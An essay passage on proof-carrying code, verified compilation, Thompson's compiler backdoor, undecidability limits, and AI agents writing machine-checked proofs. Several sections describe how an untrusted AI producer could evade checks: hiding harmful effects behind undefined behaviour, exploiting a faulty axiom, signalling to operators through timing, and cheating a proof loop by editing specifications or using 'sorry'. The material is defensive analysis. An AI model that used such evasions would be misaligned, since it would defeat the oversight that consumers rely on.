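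For the faulty program, the line 5 step would require i + 3 = i + 5, and the checker would reject the proof.

Rinard requires that for every run of the original program that exits, the new program has a run that exits with the same observable values. If the original never exits, any new program meets this requirement. Namjoshi and Xue's condition also covers endless runs. It requires that the original could have produced every sequence of observable events that the new program produces.

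Namjoshi and Xue's compiler framework follows Rinard's approach for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. One of its transformations rewrites a program into static single assignment form, in which each variable is assigned at only one place in the text. An earlier team needed about a person-year and 10,000 lines of proof to verify this transformation for every input program. Namjoshi and Xue wrote a certifying version, which generates a proof each time it runs, in three person-weeks, and its proof generator is about 100 lines long. Generating proofs added less than 20% to the running time, but checking them could take much longer because each proof breaks into many small lemmas. The checker can't yet handle transformations that reorder an unlimited number of instructions or that span several functions.

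### CompCert and the verified compiler

A verified compiler comes with a proof of a general theorem that covers replacing x + y by 3. For this optimization, the proof has two parts. The first shows that whenever the compiler's analysis reports a constant value for a variable, the variable has that value on every run of every program. The second shows that using these values to simplify an expression never changes its result. The compiler can then translate line 5 without producing any evidence for its user to check.

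Namjoshi and Xue describe the difference between verified and credible compilation in logical terms. The author of a verified compiler proves that for every program there exists a relation linking its runs to those of its translation. A credible compiler computes the relation for the program it is compiling, and a checker confirms that this relation links the runs.

CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, is a verified compiler for most of the C language. Leroy (2009), in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, puts the proof at about 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and three person-years of work. Its semantic-preservation theorem is:

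```
For all S and C:
  if    Compile(S) = OK(C)
  and   no run of S has undefined behaviour,
  then  for every behaviour B:   C ⇓ B   ⇒   S ⇓ B
```

C ⇓ B means that some run of the compiled program C produces behaviour B. The implication goes only from C to the source program S because the C language leaves some choices open. In f() + g(), for example, the compiler may call either function first, so the source can have several behaviours, and the compiled program needs to have only one of them.

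The first condition allows the compiler to report an error and produce nothing. A compiler that always did this would trivially satisfy the theorem, so the theorem is evidence that any output CompCert produces is correct, but not that CompCert is useful.

The second condition matters more to someone with an untrusted supplier. The C standard places no requirements on a program that, for example, writes past the end of an array. The effect of such a write depends on what lies next in memory, and C defines no meaning for the compiler to preserve. The Coq development proves slightly more than the statement above, namely that a program with undefined behaviour still produces the correct inputs and outputs up to the point where it goes wrong, after which anything may happen. To use the theorem in full, the consumer therefore needs a separate proof that the source has no undefined behaviour.

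The table below shows which components do the work in each method and which must be trusted. Credible compilation has its own row because it moves work from the validator to the compiler.

| Method | Who does the work | What the consumer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying compiler | The compiler adds annotations, and a prover finds a proof for each output | Verification-condition generator, proof checker, typing rules |
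| Translation validation | The validator searches for an equivalence proof after each compilation | Validator, definitions of both languages |
| Credible compilation | The compiler generates an equivalence proof for each output | Proof checker, definitions of both languages |
| Verified compiler | The compiler's author writes one proof for all programs | Proof assistant, definitions of both languages, the tools that build and run the compiler |

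A compiler can combine the two approaches. CompCert assigns variables to registers with an unverified algorithm, then checks each assignment with a validator that Leroy proved correct. The validator was easier to prove correct than the algorithm would have been, and the theorem for the whole compiler still holds.

### Looking for bugs in compilers

A large test in 2011 gave a rough measure of the CompCert proof's practical value. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour and anything else on which correct compilers may differ, so each program has only one correct output. They compiled every program with several compilers and had each version print a checksum of its global variables. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

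"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, but they lay outside the proof. Some were in the front end, the part that reads C text and simplifies it, which had no proof at the time. In others, CompCert generated PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was correct for the processor as formally described, but that description omitted the size limit and relied on the assembler to catch such numbers. After the developers fixed these problems, Csmith ran for about six CPU-years without finding a case where CompCert generated wrong code.

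Csmith's random tests found many bugs in the other compilers' optimizers but none in CompCert's verified ones. This is good evidence that the proof removed a class of bugs that ordinary engineering had left in. Random testing can't establish that no bugs remain, however, and Csmith's programs used no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

### A false rule in Special J

The PowerPC error was a gap in a description that everyone had to trust. A similar error in a proof-carrying code system was more serious because an attacker could have exploited it.

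Special J was a certifying compiler for Java from Cedilla Systems, and Necula and Lee were among its developers. Its proofs relied on typing rules for Java objects, which the consumer's checker accepted as axioms. In his Yale thesis defence, *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, League (2002) reported that one of these axioms was faulty and that the fault had gone undetected for more than three years. He called it "a major security hole".

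League's example concerns method calls. A Java object contains the address of a table of methods, and objects of different classes can have different tables. To call x.toString(), the compiled program fetches the table from x, fetches the method's address from the table, and calls the method with x as its argument. The method's code may rely on its argument having the same layout as x.

Suppose a program fetches the method from x but calls it with another object, y. Both variables have the declared type Object, so the call may look well typed. But x might belong to a class whose first field is the address of an array of bytes, and y to a class whose first field is an integer. The method would treat y's integer as an address and write to memory there, so an attacker who chose the integer would also choose where the program writes. *Typed compilation of objects* (League 2003) states the missing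 requirement, which is that the object passed to a method must be the one from which the program fetched the method, or at least belong to the same class at run time.

Even a correct checker would accept a proof that used the faulty axiom. A larger test suite of ordinary programs might never reveal the fault, because an ordinary compiler would not normally generate code that fetches a method from one object and calls it on another.

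### Foundational proof-carrying code

Appel's foundational proof-carrying code removes typing rules from what the consumer has to trust. The consumer trusts only general logic, some arithmetic and a definition of what each machine instruction does. The producer has to define every type and prove every typing rule from these.

Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, show how this works for a pair of values stored in adjacent words of memory. In Necula's system, the rule that a program may read both words of a pair is an axiom. Appel and Felty instead define what a pair is. In the definition below, m(v) is the word at address v in memory m:

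```
v is a pair of types (A, B) in memory m   means

    readable(v)  ∧  readable(v + 1)
    ∧  m(v) has type A  ∧  m(v + 1) has type B
```

The rule follows immediately from the definition. Proofs for functions and newly created data take more work, but the principle is the same. A producer could state Special J's faulty rule but could not prove it, because League's example is a counterexample.

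Appel also removes the verification-condition generator, which was 23,000 lines of C in the Cedilla version. An error in it could make the consumer check the wrong formula. Appel keeps Necula and Lee's idea of safety, that the program can always take another step, but writes the machine's rules in the logic itself. The producer then has to prove, as lemmas, the rules for reasoning about instructions that were built into the generator. The theorem is about the program as a sequence of numbers in memory, so the consumer doesn't have to trust an assembler either.

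*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) measured how small the trusted base could get. Its base was under 2,700 lines, with 803 lines of C for the checker and 1,865 lines of logic for the axioms and the safety theorem's definitions. More than half of the logic described what Sparc processor instructions do. Special J needed 36,000 trusted lines, and ordinary Java systems needed between 50,000 and 200,000. A small base can still contain an error, as CompCert's missing size limit shows, but a person can read 2,700 lines with some care.

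This makes more work for the producer. One collection of lemmas about types and instructions filled 287,285 lines when written out in full, though the small checker processed its compressed form in about ten seconds. Appel and Felty's first model couldn't handle data that a program modifies after creating it, as most programs do. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the project took from 1999 to 2005 to get all the parts working together, so that a Standard ML program could be compiled to machine code with a checkable proof of memory safety. *A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (2002) proposed a less drastic approach, which keeps the proof rules but requires a formal proof that they are sound.

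### Thompson's backdoor

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a backdoor without leaving any trace in source code. He first modified a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have found this, so he added a second modification that inserted both modifications into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete both modifications from the source. Compiling the clean source with the modified compiler would still produce a compiler that inserts the backdoor.

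A certificate of type and memory safety wouldn't rule out this attack. Accepting an extra password doesn't require confusing an integer with an address or reading past the end of an array, so Touchstone's certifier would still accept the program.

Translation validation or credible compilation would rule out Thompson's backdoor. The compiled login program accepts a password that its source rejects, so no sound proof can show that the two are equivalent. The same holds when the compiler compiles itself. This assumes that the source is clean, that the comparison covers the login program's decisions, and that the checker's executable is sound. If the consumer builds the checker with Thompson's compiler, the compiler could insert code that makes the checker accept the backdoor.

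The proof of a verified compiler rules out the backdoor in the compiler's source code. But users run an executable. To produce CompCert's executable, Coq translates the verified program into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler compiles the result. If that OCaml compiler contained a Thompson backdoor, CompCert's executable would misbehave even though the theorem remained true. The developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language similar to Standard ML, addressed this by running the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so their theorem covers the compiler's machine code. They still have to trust the proof assistant's executable, which another compiler produced.

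Appel and colleagues suggest two ways to stop this regress, both of which depend on a small checker. The consumer can build the checker with several unrelated compilers and run every version on the same proof, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler. Or a person can compare the checker's machine code with its source by hand. Their checker compiles to 3,900 instructions, which they call tedious to read but "not out of the question".

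They also argue that even if a compiler bug is unlikely to make a checker accept a false proof by accident, an adversary can study the checker and the compiler that built it, find a bug, and design a proof to trigger it.

### Which method suits an AI producer

If an AI system translates the program, or rewrites compiled code to make it faster, the consumer should require an equivalence proof for each output, as in credible compilation. A verified compiler's theorem covers one fixed procedure, whereas a language model may translate the same program differently on each attempt, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network always translates correctly. With credible compilation, the consumer doesn't need to know how the AI produced the code. Rinard expected credible compilation to let "mutually untrusting people" work on one compiler, and the same argument applies to an untrusted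 AI system.

An equivalence proof is little help when the same AI wrote the source, because any backdoor in the source would carry over to the compiled code. The AI must also prove that the source meets the consumer's specification. It is then often simpler for the consumer to take the source and its proof, and compile the source with a verified compiler that the consumer controls. The AI can work in a language where proofs are easier, and the consumer has only the source proof to check. If the language is C, the specification must require the absence of undefined behaviour. Otherwise the AI could use a single out-of-bounds write to hide a harmful effect, because CompCert's theorem no longer applies once the program's behaviour is undefined.

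A certificate like Touchstone's is enough for a consumer who needs only memory safety. Foundational proofs are safer because they don't take typing rules on trust, and an AI searching for any proof that passes might find a false rule sooner than an ordinary compiler would. Their main drawback has been the labour of proving everything from the machine's definition. AI may reduce that labour, as it may for verified compilers. The agent-written proof mentioned in the first section was for part of a verified compiler called CertiCoq.

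## What moving the burden of proof to the producer changes

A smaller trusted base makes a passed check more reliable, but it isn't a reason for the consumer to ask for a proof, because the consumer could run an analysis tool on the code instead. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, sets the exact limit on what such a tool can do.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem concerns extensional properties, which depend only on what a program computes. Returning the square of the input is an extensional property, but having fewer than 100 instructions isn't, because a longer program can compute the same thing. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

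```
If P is a non-trivial extensional property,
no algorithm correctly answers "does program p have P?" for every program p.
```

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose an algorithm HALTS(p, x) could. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program p, calls HALTS(p, p), and loops forever if the answer is yes or halts if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly when HALTS(D, D) returns no, so HALTS is wrong about D.

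Now suppose some algorithm HAS_P decides property P. Let LOOP be a program that never halts on any input, and assume that LOOP lacks P. (If LOOP has P, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose any program G that has P. To find out whether a program a halts on an input x, write this program:

```
T(y):   run a on x and discard the result
        run G on y and return its result
```

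If a halts on x, T gets past its first line and computes what G computes, so T has P. If a never halts on x, T never returns anything, like LOOP, so T lacks P. We could therefore use HAS_P(T) to decide whether a halts on x. No algorithm can do that for every a and x, so HAS_P doesn't exist.

The same construction works for forbidden operations. If the second line of T performs one, T is safe exactly if a never halts on x. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Testing wouldn't help, because there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

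Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides a nontrivial property of behaviour for all programs, but people can still prove theorems about particular programs, and often do. The theorem covers only extensional properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how it computes it, so whether it applies to "contains no optimizer" depends on how one reads "optimizer".

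### Why requiring a proof avoids the obstacle

In proof-carrying code, the consumer only has to check whether the attached proof establishes the program's safety predicate, rather than decide whether the program is safe. This check always finishes because the program and the proof are finite and the consumer doesn't run the program.

Rice's argument does not apply to a consumer that accepts a program only if it comes with a valid safety proof. Suppose someone submits a program that runs a on x and then performs the forbidden operation. If the consumer accepts it, a never halts on x. If the consumer refuses it, a might halt, or it might run forever without the producer having found a proof. The consumer therefore doesn't solve the halting problem, because a refusal doesn't show that a halts.

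The consumer will therefore refuse some safe programs, which makes the system less useful but no less safe. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents build checkers for the results of untrusted solvers, accepts the same tradeoff. It treats a checker's rejection of a correct certificate as a loss of coverage that does not affect soundness.

An analysis tool can also work within the limits of Rice's theorem by sometimes returning "don't know". The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks modern relatives of the packet filters, rejects any program it can't prove safe. But such a tool has to find the justification itself, so it accepts only programs that its built-in methods can handle. With proof-carrying code, the producer finds the proof. It can spend a month on one proof, or use an idea that nobody had when the consumer wrote the checker, and the consumer still only has to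 check the proof.

### Safe programs without proofs

The exact drawback of moving the burden of proof to the producer depends on whether the set of acceptable programs is enumerable, meaning that some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. Pérez-Acle shows that machine-checkable evidence can cover exactly the enumerable sets. Given a proof checker, a machine can confirm members by trying every possible proof in turn. Conversely, if a procedure confirms a program after k steps, k can serve as the proof, since anyone can rerun those steps.

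A machine can list every program that performs a forbidden operation by running all programs in parallel and recording those that perform it. If a machine could also list every program that never performs it, it could decide whether any program is safe by waiting for the program to appear on one of the two lists. The undecidability of the halting problem rules this out. A machine can list every program that a proof system proves safe by checking all possible proofs, so every sound proof system must leave some safe programs unproved. There are infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely many, a consumer could add an axiom stating that each one is safe, and the resulting sound system would prove every safe program safe.

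One of the omitted programs is easy to write down:

```
q:   for each possible proof c, in order of length:
         if c is a valid proof that q is safe,
             perform the forbidden operation
```

Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own text in this way. If a proof that q is safe existed, q would find it and perform the forbidden operation, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, no such proof exists, so q searches forever and is safe. The length of q is about that of the proof checker plus a fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the fixed part took fewer than 950 characters. None of the certifiers approved its own q, and no q performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

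The proof above that q is safe assumes that the proof system is sound, which a sound system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove about itself. The consumer could add that assumption as an axiom, which would make q's safety provable, but the same construction would then produce a new program with no safety proof in the enlarged system. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar construction to AI verifiers that may abstain. For any well-behaved, calibrated verifier, it gives a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the verifier always abstains.

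Even a program that has a proof may have only extremely long ones. Suppose a computable function f limited their length, so that every provably safe program of length n had a proof no longer than f(n). A machine could then find out whether a program has a proof by checking every file up to that length. Consider this program:

```
r:   use f to find out whether r has a proof of safety
     if it has one, perform the forbidden operation
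     if it has none, stop
```

If r had a proof, r would perform the forbidden operation and the system would be unsound. If r had none, r would stop without performing it, and a step-by-step record of that finite run would prove r safe. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so f doesn't exist. This argument holds for any sound system that can use the record of a finite run as a proof. In practice, a consumer has to limit the size of the proofs it will check and refuse programs that need larger ones.

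Some requirements have a complete proof system. One such requirement is "calls the audit routine on input 0", because a finite record of the program making that call proves it meets the requirement. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require, where they can, that a program visibly do something rather than that it never do something.

A time limit also makes every case decidable in principle, but some cases take a long time to decide. A program can run the consumer's checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. With a limit of T steps, a checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on some programs. Nobody knows whether every program that is safe within such a limit has a short proof that is quick to check. Showing that they all do would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

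### When the producer chooses the program

Nobody is likely to need q or the Goldbach program. A consumer wants a task done, and the producer may supply any program that does the task and has a proof.

If the requirement is a prohibition, and a simple test can recognise each forbidden operation just before it happens, the producer can always supply a provably safe program for a task that a safe program can do. It can insert these tests into any program, for example before an array access that is hard to prove safe, so that the program halts instead of breaking the rule. If the original program was safe, the tests never stop it and its results stay the same. The incompleteness of the proof system then adds some running time but doesn't prevent the producer from supplying a program for any such task.

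This doesn't work for a requirement that something must eventually happen. Suppose the consumer wants a proof that a program answers every input. List the programs that have such a proof as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, and define:

```
f(n)  =  pₙ(n) + 1
```

A program can compute f for every n by searching for the nth such proof and running the program it concerns. But f and pₙ give different answers on input n, so no program on the list computes f. This means that no program for f has a proof that it always answers, so the proof requirement rules out the task whichever program the producer writes. The task is artificial, however. For an ordinary task, the producer can often add a time limit after which the program reports failure, if the consumer accepts that as an answer.

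Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language, and sound methods settled the safety question for 98.2% of them. In a random sample of 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. These figures don't apply to real software, which isn't written by picking instructions at random, but they support Pérez-Acle's view that the hard cases come mainly from programs designed to defeat the checker. A hostile producer gains little by designing such a program, because a consumer who requires proofs will refuse it.

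### Papers that call advanced AI unverifiable

Several recent papers use theorems of this kind to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concludes that a system can't be both fully general and certifiably safe. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) derives a trilemma in which no verification procedure can be sound, fast and complete (able to certify every aligned system). *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity.

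| Argument | Premise | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbau Mezquita, from Rice | The verifier must decide an arbitrary program | No algorithm is right about all systems |
| Gumbau Mezquita, from Gödel | All proofs come from one consistent system that includes arithmetic | Some true statements have no proof |
| Gumbau Mezquita, from Trakhtenbrot | The verifier must handle any statement about all finite structures | No procedure lists all such statements that are true |
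| Gumbau Mezquita, on self-modification | The verifier must predict, for an arbitrary program, whether its next change alters its safety status | No algorithm is right about all programs |
| Agarwal, from complexity and Rice | The verifier must be right about every system in a broad class | It can't be fast for all neural networks, under standard assumptions, or exist at all for systems that can run any program |
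| Agarwal, from sampling | The verifier sees outputs for finitely many inputs | It can't certify every aligned system without also certifying a misaligned one |
| Hasan | The verifier must prove that a behaviour complies and that it is complex | Beyond some complexity, no proof of both exists |

Except for Hasan's, these results concern a verifier that must handle every system or every statement of some kind. None of them rules out proving that one chosen program is safe.

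Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to answer the objection that real computers are finite. But he accepts that exhaustive search can decide safety for a fixed finite system, though it may take impractically long. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs that cover every finite machine at once. For example, a program that has no instruction for opening a network connection and cannot add one will never execute such an instruction, however much memory the machine has.

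His theorem doesn't imply his further claim that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe unless its behaviour eventually stops changing. Suppose the required property is that the system answers every input, and the first version always answers 1. Each update adds one to every answer, except that a version answering 0 to input 0 would become one that never answers. This update rule meets all the theorem's conditions, and no algorithm can predict its effect on every possible starting system. But starting from the version that always answers 1, later versions answer 2, 3, 4 and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that every version answers every input.

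Agarwal assumes in her sampling argument that a fast verifier learns about a system only from its outputs. In her main example, a system outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries other inputs can't tell them apart. A verifier that reads θ can check alignment with one comparison. In her experiment on a small neural network, a method that reads the network's weights certified infinitely many inputs, covering 49% of the intended safe region. Gumbau Mezquita, who argues that a weaker supervisor must miss some violations, also assumes that the supervisor sees only a limited part of the system's behaviour. A proof checker, by contrast, reads the program and a proof that covers every input.

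Hasan measures the complexity of a behaviour by the length of the shortest program that outputs a record of it. Gregory Chaitin proved that a fixed proof system can't prove that any record is more complex than a certain limit. Hasan's result therefore concerns the claim that a behaviour is both compliant and complex, but a consumer only needs to know that it complies. If the policy is that every record must begin with 0, a verifier can confirm compliance by reading one digit, however complex the rest is. Half of all records comply with this policy, so it also satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant records are plentiful. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof to each output.

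Agarwal's trilemma leaves room for proof-carrying code because it allows a procedure to be sound and fast if it may reject some aligned systems. She also notes that the strict undecidability result doesn't apply to today's language models, which have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, though the complexity result still does. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on her work but acknowledges that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) likewise finds that guarantees for self-improving systems can't hold uniformly when evaluation is unlimited, but designers can recover them by setting bounds.

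These papers give good reasons not to expect an automatic inspector that can judge any AI system. Gumbau Mezquita considers proof-carrying code as an alternative and describes its drawback as the loss of safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That description is fair, though the loss may be small when the producer can choose another program.

### What the consumer still has to do

The producer can take over the search for a proof, but the consumer still has to choose the property, read the theorem and trust the checker. The value of a passed check depends on the property, and no proof can show that the consumer chose the right one. Reading the theorem is easy when the consumer's own software computes it, as in Necula and Lee's system. It is harder when an AI writes both the theorem and the definitions it uses. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* lets AI agents write all the code and proofs, but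 relies on a specification only after a person has reviewed it. The checker needs the same care, since a faulty one could accept an invalid proof.

### An AI that outputs one bit

AI safety researchers have considered an extreme way to limit what an AI can do, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics. A very capable AI, isolated from the world, looks for a proof and passes it to a small checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads the proof, and the operators destroy the machine afterwards.

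One can argue for this design by starting with an AI that only answers questions and removing its dangers one at a time. An AI that writes long answers could manipulate the people who read them. Limiting the answers to a few bits still lets it send signals through their timing, so the operators have to control the timing too. Even one bit is risky if the question is which of two policies is better, because nobody can check the answer, and an AI with bad goals could pick the policy that helps it. If the AI must instead prove a preset theorem to a sound checker, a 1 means the theorem is true. The AI could still hold back a proof it has found, so a 0 means little, but it has almost no other influence.

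The main objection is that this AI would be of little use. A reliable report that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would interest mathematicians, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. People who work on AI safety rarely know which theorem they need, because most of their work is finding the right statement.

The AI would be far more useful if it could propose theorems, or design a new AI and prove something about it. But the original AI would then choose both the design and the property to prove, and people would build on the result. The proof could be valid even if the design contained a trap that the proved property didn't cover.

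A program with a proof attached falls between the one-bit oracle and an AI that proposes its own designs. A ten-kilobyte program contains about 80,000 bits chosen by the AI, and the consumer runs it. But the consumer sets the specification beforehand, and nobody has to read the code and risk being persuaded by it. The AI's remaining freedom depends on the specification. The safety policy for Necula's list routine accepts any permitted program that returns an integer, whereas a specification that fixes the output for every input leaves the AI mainly the choice of how to compute it. If the AI also writes the specification, the consumer again has to judge a proposal from a system it doesn't trust.

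The charge of uselessness is much weaker against proved software. People often know which theorem they want about a program long before anyone can prove it, as with the theorem that CompCert preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. A proved program is also useful for the job it does, and its proof can bring benefits nobody asked for. For example, a proof that a C program gives the right result on every input also rules out buffer overflows, because they are undefined behaviour and would make the proof fail.

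This reply meets a lower standard than the one set by the original objection, which was about protecting the world from dangerous AI. Proved software could help with that by closing security holes that a hostile AI might use. It would help much less against an AI that works by persuading people.

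## Whether AI systems can supply the proofs

Necula and Lee had to write loop invariants by hand, and finding proofs has remained the producer's main difficulty. In 2024, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford proposed proof-carrying code completions, in which a language model that suggests code must also supply a proof for the user to check. By mid-2026, AI agents supervised by an expert had produced proofs thousands of lines long about realistic software, but unsupervised agents still failed most tasks drawn from real software libraries.

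### The working loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. Simplified, the specification is:

```
For all lists v1 and v2 that contain only 0s and 1s:
    add(v1, v2) contains only 0s and 1s, and
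    value(add(v1, v2)) = value(v1) + value(v2)
```

The model has to write the function "add" and prove this statement about it. A script runs the following loop:

1. The script gives the model the specification, with blanks for the program and the proof.
2. The model fills in the blanks.
3. The script looks for known ways of cheating, such as changing the specification or using Lean's "sorry" command, which makes Lean accept a statement without a proof.
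4. The checker examines the completed file.
5. If step 3 or 4 finds a problem, the script sends the error messages to the model, which revises the program, the proof or both.

Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts at most tasks. Coding agents can run much the same loop by themselves for hours.

Checkers differ in how much of the proof the producer must supply. Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (for Ada) use SMT solvers, programs that search automatically for proofs of logical formulas. The producer adds annotations such as loop invariants, and the solver tries to prove the resulting verification conditions. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the producer writes the proof, and a small kernel checks it. Models succeed more often with solvers, which find much of the proof themselves. But annotations aren't a proof, so the consumer has to run the solver again and trust its answer. Lean and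 Rocq are therefore closer to proof-carrying code as Necula and Lee conceived it.

When a proof fails, Lean and Rocq also show the model which goal remains and which facts are available, whereas a solver may just time out. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent the same project in Rocq and in Dafny, with 30 minutes for each. The agent finished in Rocq but not in Dafny. Fang and Xiong attribute the difference to the information Rocq gives about failed proofs, but a single comparison can't establish that.

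The model can also make a proof easier by choosing a different program. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a list. One program recursively compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same recursion. A shorter program goes through the list, keeping the largest number so far. To prove the shorter program correct, the model has to find a more general statement about its result from any starting value, and nothing in the specification suggests that statement.

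P³ is a workflow in which the model plans the program and proof together before writing either. One hard task was deleting an entry from a balanced search tree. A rival workflow, in which the model chose the program before planning the proof, produced 6,344 lines without completing the proof. The same workflow succeeded in 1,176 lines with a different program. Using P³, the model compared plans for both programs before choosing one, and finished in 1,105 lines.

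### Who writes the specification

A model that receives a finished program and its specification only has to write the proof. If it receives only the specification, it also writes the program and can choose one that is easy to prove correct. If it starts from an English description, it has to write the specification as well, and the checker can't detect whether the model misread the description.

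Fang and Xiong tried the last of these. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 the English requirements for an interpreter that executes, in software, the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. With no further human help, the agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including specifications, code and proofs. A translation tool, which the consumer has to trust, turned the code into 2,848 lines of C++. The result passed 265 tests written by a language model and did not crash on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs.

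The specifications give less assurance than one might infer from these numbers. One instruction, JALR, jumps to an address that the processor computes by adding an offset to a register and clearing the last bit. The agent's specification requires this address to equal the result of the same helper functions that the agent's program calls to compute it. If the agent had misread how to extend the 12-bit offset to a full word, the program and the specification would contain the same error, and the proof would still pass. The agent also proved separately that the last bit is always zero, but this independently checks only that detail.

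### A compression library in Lean

For lean-zip, people could judge the main theorem without reading the code. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes how Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, had Claude convert the C library zlib to Lean. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little guidance. It wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved its key properties. Simplified, the main theorem is:

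```
For all data smaller than 2^30 bytes, and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) succeeds and returns data
```

The size limit is about one gigabyte. De Moura says it comes from a step budget Claude used in the proof, and he expects a human engineer would have removed it.

The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't prove that other programs can read the files, though zlib's tests provide some evidence that they can. When de Moura wrote, work was still in progress on a faster version and a proof that it matches the readable one.

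The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, then looked for bugs in lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. The blogger first removed lean-zip's theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the search wouldn't know anyone had verified the code. The agent, also Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found two defects outside the proved part.

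The first bug was in the archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. A header gives the size of the compressed data, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the number with the actual file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes could therefore crash the program.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that runs underneath every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. If a file specified a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far past them. An attacker can often exploit this kind of error. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote.

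The lack of memory errors in lean-zip is due more to Lean's own rules than to the round-trip theorem. Those rules prevent most such errors even in programs nobody has proved anything about, and Claude credited them in its assessment of the code. The campaign looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so it provides little evidence about wrong answers. The runtime error matters more for proof-carrying code, because the small kernel that checks Lean proofs is only part of what a consumer has to trust to run the program.

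### A compiler pass in CertiCoq

CertiCoq is a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. One of its passes gives every intermediate result a name, so f(g(x)) becomes "let r = g(x) in f(r)". Zoe Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proved this pass correct for programs that terminate.

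Claude had a similar proof to follow, because human experts had spent several months proving a related pass correct. Someone had also started a proof for the new pass by hand but gave up after about 1,200 lines. Claude first tried to finish that attempt and got stuck repeating the same mistakes. It did better when it started again with the experts' proof as a template. Over about 96 hours, it produced 7,783 lines of Rocq, compared with 5,294 in the experts' proof.

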